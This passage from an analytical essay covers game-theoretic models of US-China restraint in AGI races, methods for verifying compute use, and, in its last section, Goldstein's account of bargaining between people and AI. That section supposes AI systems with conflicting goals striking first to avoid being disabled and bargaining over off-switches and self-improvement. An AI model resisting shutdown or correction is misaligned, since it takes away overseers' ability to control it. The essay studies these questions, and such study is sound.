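Suppose its rival catches it with probability *q* in each period, and both then race forever. As before, mutual restraint pays each side 2 per period, cheating on a state that holds back pays 3, and an open race pays 0. A state that always complies gets 2/(1 − δ). A state that cheats until its rival finds out gets

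3 + 3δ(1 − *q*) + 3δ²(1 − *q*)² + … = 3/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)).

Complying is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

The discount factor falls as AGI approaches because the game becomes less likely to continue for another period. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that states value next year 95% as much as this year and that AGI ends the game, after which nobody is rewarded or punished for earlier conduct.

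| Yearly chance of catching a cheat | Minimum discount factor | Highest yearly chance of AGI at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 65% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.83 | 12% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. They are based on the assumptions that a state can't infer cheating from its own results, that cheating always brings the same small gain, and that the victim survives to retaliate. If secret work could bring permanent dominance, the rivals would be more like Fearon's gunslingers, and even a high chance of detection might not deter cheating.

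The calculation also leaves out false alarms. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 20 to each side. If there is a 10% chance each period that a false alarm ends the agreement, that value falls to about 10.5. A more sensitive monitoring system could therefore do harm if it often mistook ordinary computing for a violation.

### Oversight at home

The chance of detection is partly under the control of the state that might cheat. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon (2026), builds this into a model with two stages:

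1. Each state decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires.
2. The states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In every period each can comply, race openly or cheat in secret, and neither directly observes whether the other complies.

A government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. Sytsma and Moon therefore treat registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports as part of national security. Voluntary company pledges are a poor substitute, since a company can usually revise its pledge without anyone else's agreement.

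In the simpler calculation above, stronger oversight at home raises the probability that a rival would catch the state cheating. With no chance of detection, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain restraint. Accepting oversight therefore gives the state a reason to do what it said, as the penalty did for the threatener in the first section.

Both states have to accept transparency. With a discount factor of 0.75, each must face at least a one-in-six chance per period of being caught cheating. If one state's industry is open enough for a 50% chance of detection but the other's allows only 5%, the agreement fails because the second state would cheat. Sytsma and Moon find that restraint therefore depends on whichever rival has more to lose from transparency. They suggest that the other side might offer technical help or share a monitoring platform.

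Two rival states may both prefer restraint and still avoid oversight because each doubts that the other will accept it. A state gains little from oversight if its rival remains impossible to check. If the states build the means of verification early, they will be able to choose restraint later.

Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating even without inspectors. Suppose the danger of a secret training run lowers the cheater's expected payoff from 3 to 2.5. With a 10% chance of detection, the minimum discount factor falls from 0.83 to 0.71. If the danger lowered the payoff to 2 or less, the state would have no reason to cheat.

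But a state might cheat in ways that improve its position without adding much danger, such as secretly stockpiling chips. It might also think its own scientists can avoid an accident. Sytsma and Moon conclude that only detection can deter cheating aimed purely at reaching AGI first.

Detection deters cheating less as AGI seems nearer, because less time remains to punish it. In the table above, even certain detection fails to deter cheating once the yearly chance of AGI passes about 65%. Sytsma and Moon argue that by then, the only arrangements that may still deter cheating are those that make what happens after AGI depend on what states did before it. They want states to develop these arrangements early, while ordinary punishment can still support them.

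Such an arrangement might promise a share of AGI's benefits to every state that had held back. It would face the problem from the pie example, since the state that reached AGI would have the least need to honour the promise. The promise would be more believable if others already controlled something the winner still needed, such as chip factories or money held abroad.

### When holding back needs only reassurance

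An earlier RAND model shows how the size of the shared danger changes the kind of commitment that states need. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *c*. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

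(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The advantage from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80 = 20, before subtracting the harm. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Shared harm of 10 | Shared harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
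| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

With a harm of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. With a harm of 30, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each still would if it expected the other to, because it would get a payoff of 30 instead of 10. The countries then need enough evidence of each other's restraint to keep either from accelerating out of fear, but they no longer need a penalty for cheating.

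That second result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. If a second racer added more than 20 in harm, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival races. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. They also assume that both countries assess the dangers the same way, which seems optimistic.

Abraham and colleagues then extend the race over many rounds. Suppose the shared harm is 10 and each round before AGI brings a country 5 if both hold back, 3 if both accelerate and 8 if it accelerates alone. Once either accelerates, both accelerate in every later round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, holding back is worth 105 and accelerating is worth 83.5. If the chance is 50%, holding back is worth 65 and accelerating is worth 65.5, so restraint breaks down.

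The final stretch is dangerous in this model, as it is in the later one, but here each country sees at once when the other accelerates. The later model mainly adds secret cheating. It also makes fear of catastrophe seem less reliable as a restraint, because a country that cheats may find a way to get ahead that it does not consider dangerous.

### What inspectors could check

Large AI models need many specialised chips, which need buildings and electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification and enforcement methods, reports that a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, can be detected, though this figure comes from one analysis. Smaller sites may be detectable too, but researchers have not studied active concealment enough to say how well a determined state could hide a site.

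A site of that size, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses a systemic risk. The problem is likely to grow because hardware and algorithms keep improving. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the number of actors with a reason to acquire a capability rises steadily as the cost of reproducing it falls.

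Inspectors could use several methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising mechanisms for finding covert projects, monitoring declared organisations, checking declared chips and limiting the spread of dangerous knowledge. It ranks them by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits, so the list can help inspectors decide what to try, but it doesn't measure how well each mechanism would work.

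Several weak detection methods can be more effective together. If three methods each have a 10% chance of catching a cheat in a year, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. The minimum discount factor in the earlier calculation then falls from 0.83 to 0.65. The gain is smaller if one way of hiding, such as building underground, defeats several methods at once.

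Known laboratories are much easier to monitor than hidden ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* notes that companies already log their experiments and their use of computing power. A company could let inspectors read these logs and its internal messages, and AI agents could search them for violations. Inspectors could also work on site, question employees and examine the hardware.

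It is harder to check what a declared data centre is doing if an agreement bans training but lets people keep using existing models, since the same chips can do both. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three measures, at least one of which its author would need to see before being confident that checks would slow training substantially:

- proof that accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
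- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- recomputing outputs closely enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%

The author knows of no prototype that reaches any of these thresholds. Large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly, so physical measures, such as unplugging the cables between racks, might be a simpler way to slow training.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers a wider range of tools, including mechanisms built into chips, monitoring of electrical infrastructure and secure enclosures around AI hardware. Both sides might verify the hardware and code together in such an enclosure. This would be more useful between rivals than the sealed processors described earlier, which require both sides to trust the manufacturer.

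### Openness against security

Nuclear inspectors had an easier task in one respect, because they could check the size of what left a missile factory without learning everything that happened inside. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

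A banned AI model has no such outward sign. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and deeply entangled. Inspectors would have to look closely at both economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. That could help states limit weapons, but not the training of a general model that is dangerous no matter who controls it.

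The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Cryptographic proofs like those described earlier could partly achieve this. As Lawfare explains, a state could run an agreed program on its private records and prove the result to its rival. The program might report whether any training run exceeded the limit. But the proof covers only the records the state put in, so its rival would still need another way to find undeclared chips.

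Rivals may also distrust the equipment itself. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, the United States and Russia held arms control talks for decades without agreeing on a chip design that both could trust. Each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it.

An essay in War on the Rocks argues that solving one problem in verifying an AI agreement can make another worse. More inspection exposes more valuable information, but limiting inspection leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them infer secrets from what they see. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use any remaining doubt to demand more inspection. The essay suggests that a weaker agreement is promising, one in which states warn each other about developments without limiting them. This would make surprises less damaging, and states would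 have to reveal less than they would under a cap on capabilities.

### The sceptics' case

Even perfect monitoring would only show a state that its rival had cheated. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how states should respond, and how the United States and China would each check that the other enforces the rules at home. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which may obstruct an agreement before technical limits do.

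In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin doubts that traditional regulation can control the development of frontier AI. He argues that verification is harder than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, that countries will comply only as far as it suits them, and that restraint means giving up benefits that voters and businesses want. Giving up those benefits is a problem even for an agreement that begins well, because the sacrifice continues every year while people cannot see the disaster it prevents.

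Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object specifically to an agreement with China. They argue that China has repeatedly accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing its obligations. They think an agreement would hurt the United States more than China because courts would hold American companies to the rules.

That history is a good reason not to rely on Chinese courts or regulators alone. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that each side enforces by resuming its own development when the other cheats, since this punishment needs no court. The harder problem for such an agreement is whether the United States would detect cheating in time.

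*Local detours on a narrow path* acknowledges that China's regulators may also lack the independence or power to supply reliable evidence. It offers civil nuclear power as a counterexample, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese sites alongside national bodies within Party-led ministries. This suggests that competent oversight does not require full independence, although a power station is much less secret than a frontier AI laboratory.

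So far the two governments have reached only a modest agreement. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) cites their November 2024 statement that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Each government probably wants to keep that control anyway, so the statement is weak evidence that either would honour a promise that required a sacrifice.

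Preparations for a stronger agreement could begin before either government decides it wants one. In July 2026, over 1,300 people working at leading AI developers urged the US government to prepare with other countries to control how fast AI automates AI research. The Institute for Progress, which reports the figure, recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If Sytsma and Moon are right about the final stretch, waiting until the danger is obvious could leave too little time for those measures to work.

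### Promises between people and AI systems

The same commitment problem could arise between people and AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers AI systems that reason strategically, have goals in conflict with ours and are roughly as powerful as humanity. AI is the rising side because its abilities grow as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and this growth could accelerate if AI systems improve themselves. People might not trust such a system to keep a bargain once it became stronger, so they might try to disable it early. A system that expected this would have a reason to act first.

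Some of the most important bargains would change the balance of power. For example, an AI system would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even limited improvement shifts some power.

That may be too pessimistic. Powell describes Fearon's later proof that states can bargain over a source of power without fighting if small concessions change the odds only slightly. If war destroys a fifth of the pie, as in the earlier example, the odds must jump by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain. Rivals might therefore be able to negotiate over small, measurable improvements. An off-switch is harder to divide into steps, because people either can turn the system off or cannot.

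Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, to keep the shift in power small, and measuring capabilities better. Measurement matters because the two sides may also fight if each overestimates its chances of winning. People have no earlier wars with AI to judge from, and might assume that an AI system could never be a serious opponent.

If fighting broke out, the two sides might struggle to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the restrained side gets nothing. Each should therefore show restraint only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

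Human enemies can coordinate on restraint by using familiar boundaries, such as coastlines or the ban on attacking civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, so Goldstein considers giving them territory and designing them to resemble people in other ways. Another proposal is to let AI systems take part in democratic institutions, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own.

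Goldstein has also proposed, with the legal scholar Peter Salib, giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. This could make promises between AI systems and people credible in both directions. An AI system with property could put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke its promise. It could also sue a person who broke a promise to it, and the prospect of further trade would give both sides a reason to keep their word.

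The courts would have to remain strong enough to enforce these rights against both parties. While people still had the power, they could repeal the rights, or retrain or delete the AI system that held them. If AI became much stronger than people, it could ignore the courts.

Goldstein's analysis excludes cases where one side can win with almost no losses, because bargaining models do not apply to them. Bargains become fragile well before that point. If war destroyed only 1% of what the two sides were dividing, Powell's condition would predict war after a sudden shift in power of little more than one percentage point. A cap on AI capabilities could prevent large shifts, but every country and company able to exceed it would have to comply. People would therefore need to verify each other's restraint before they could offer an AI system a stable bargain.
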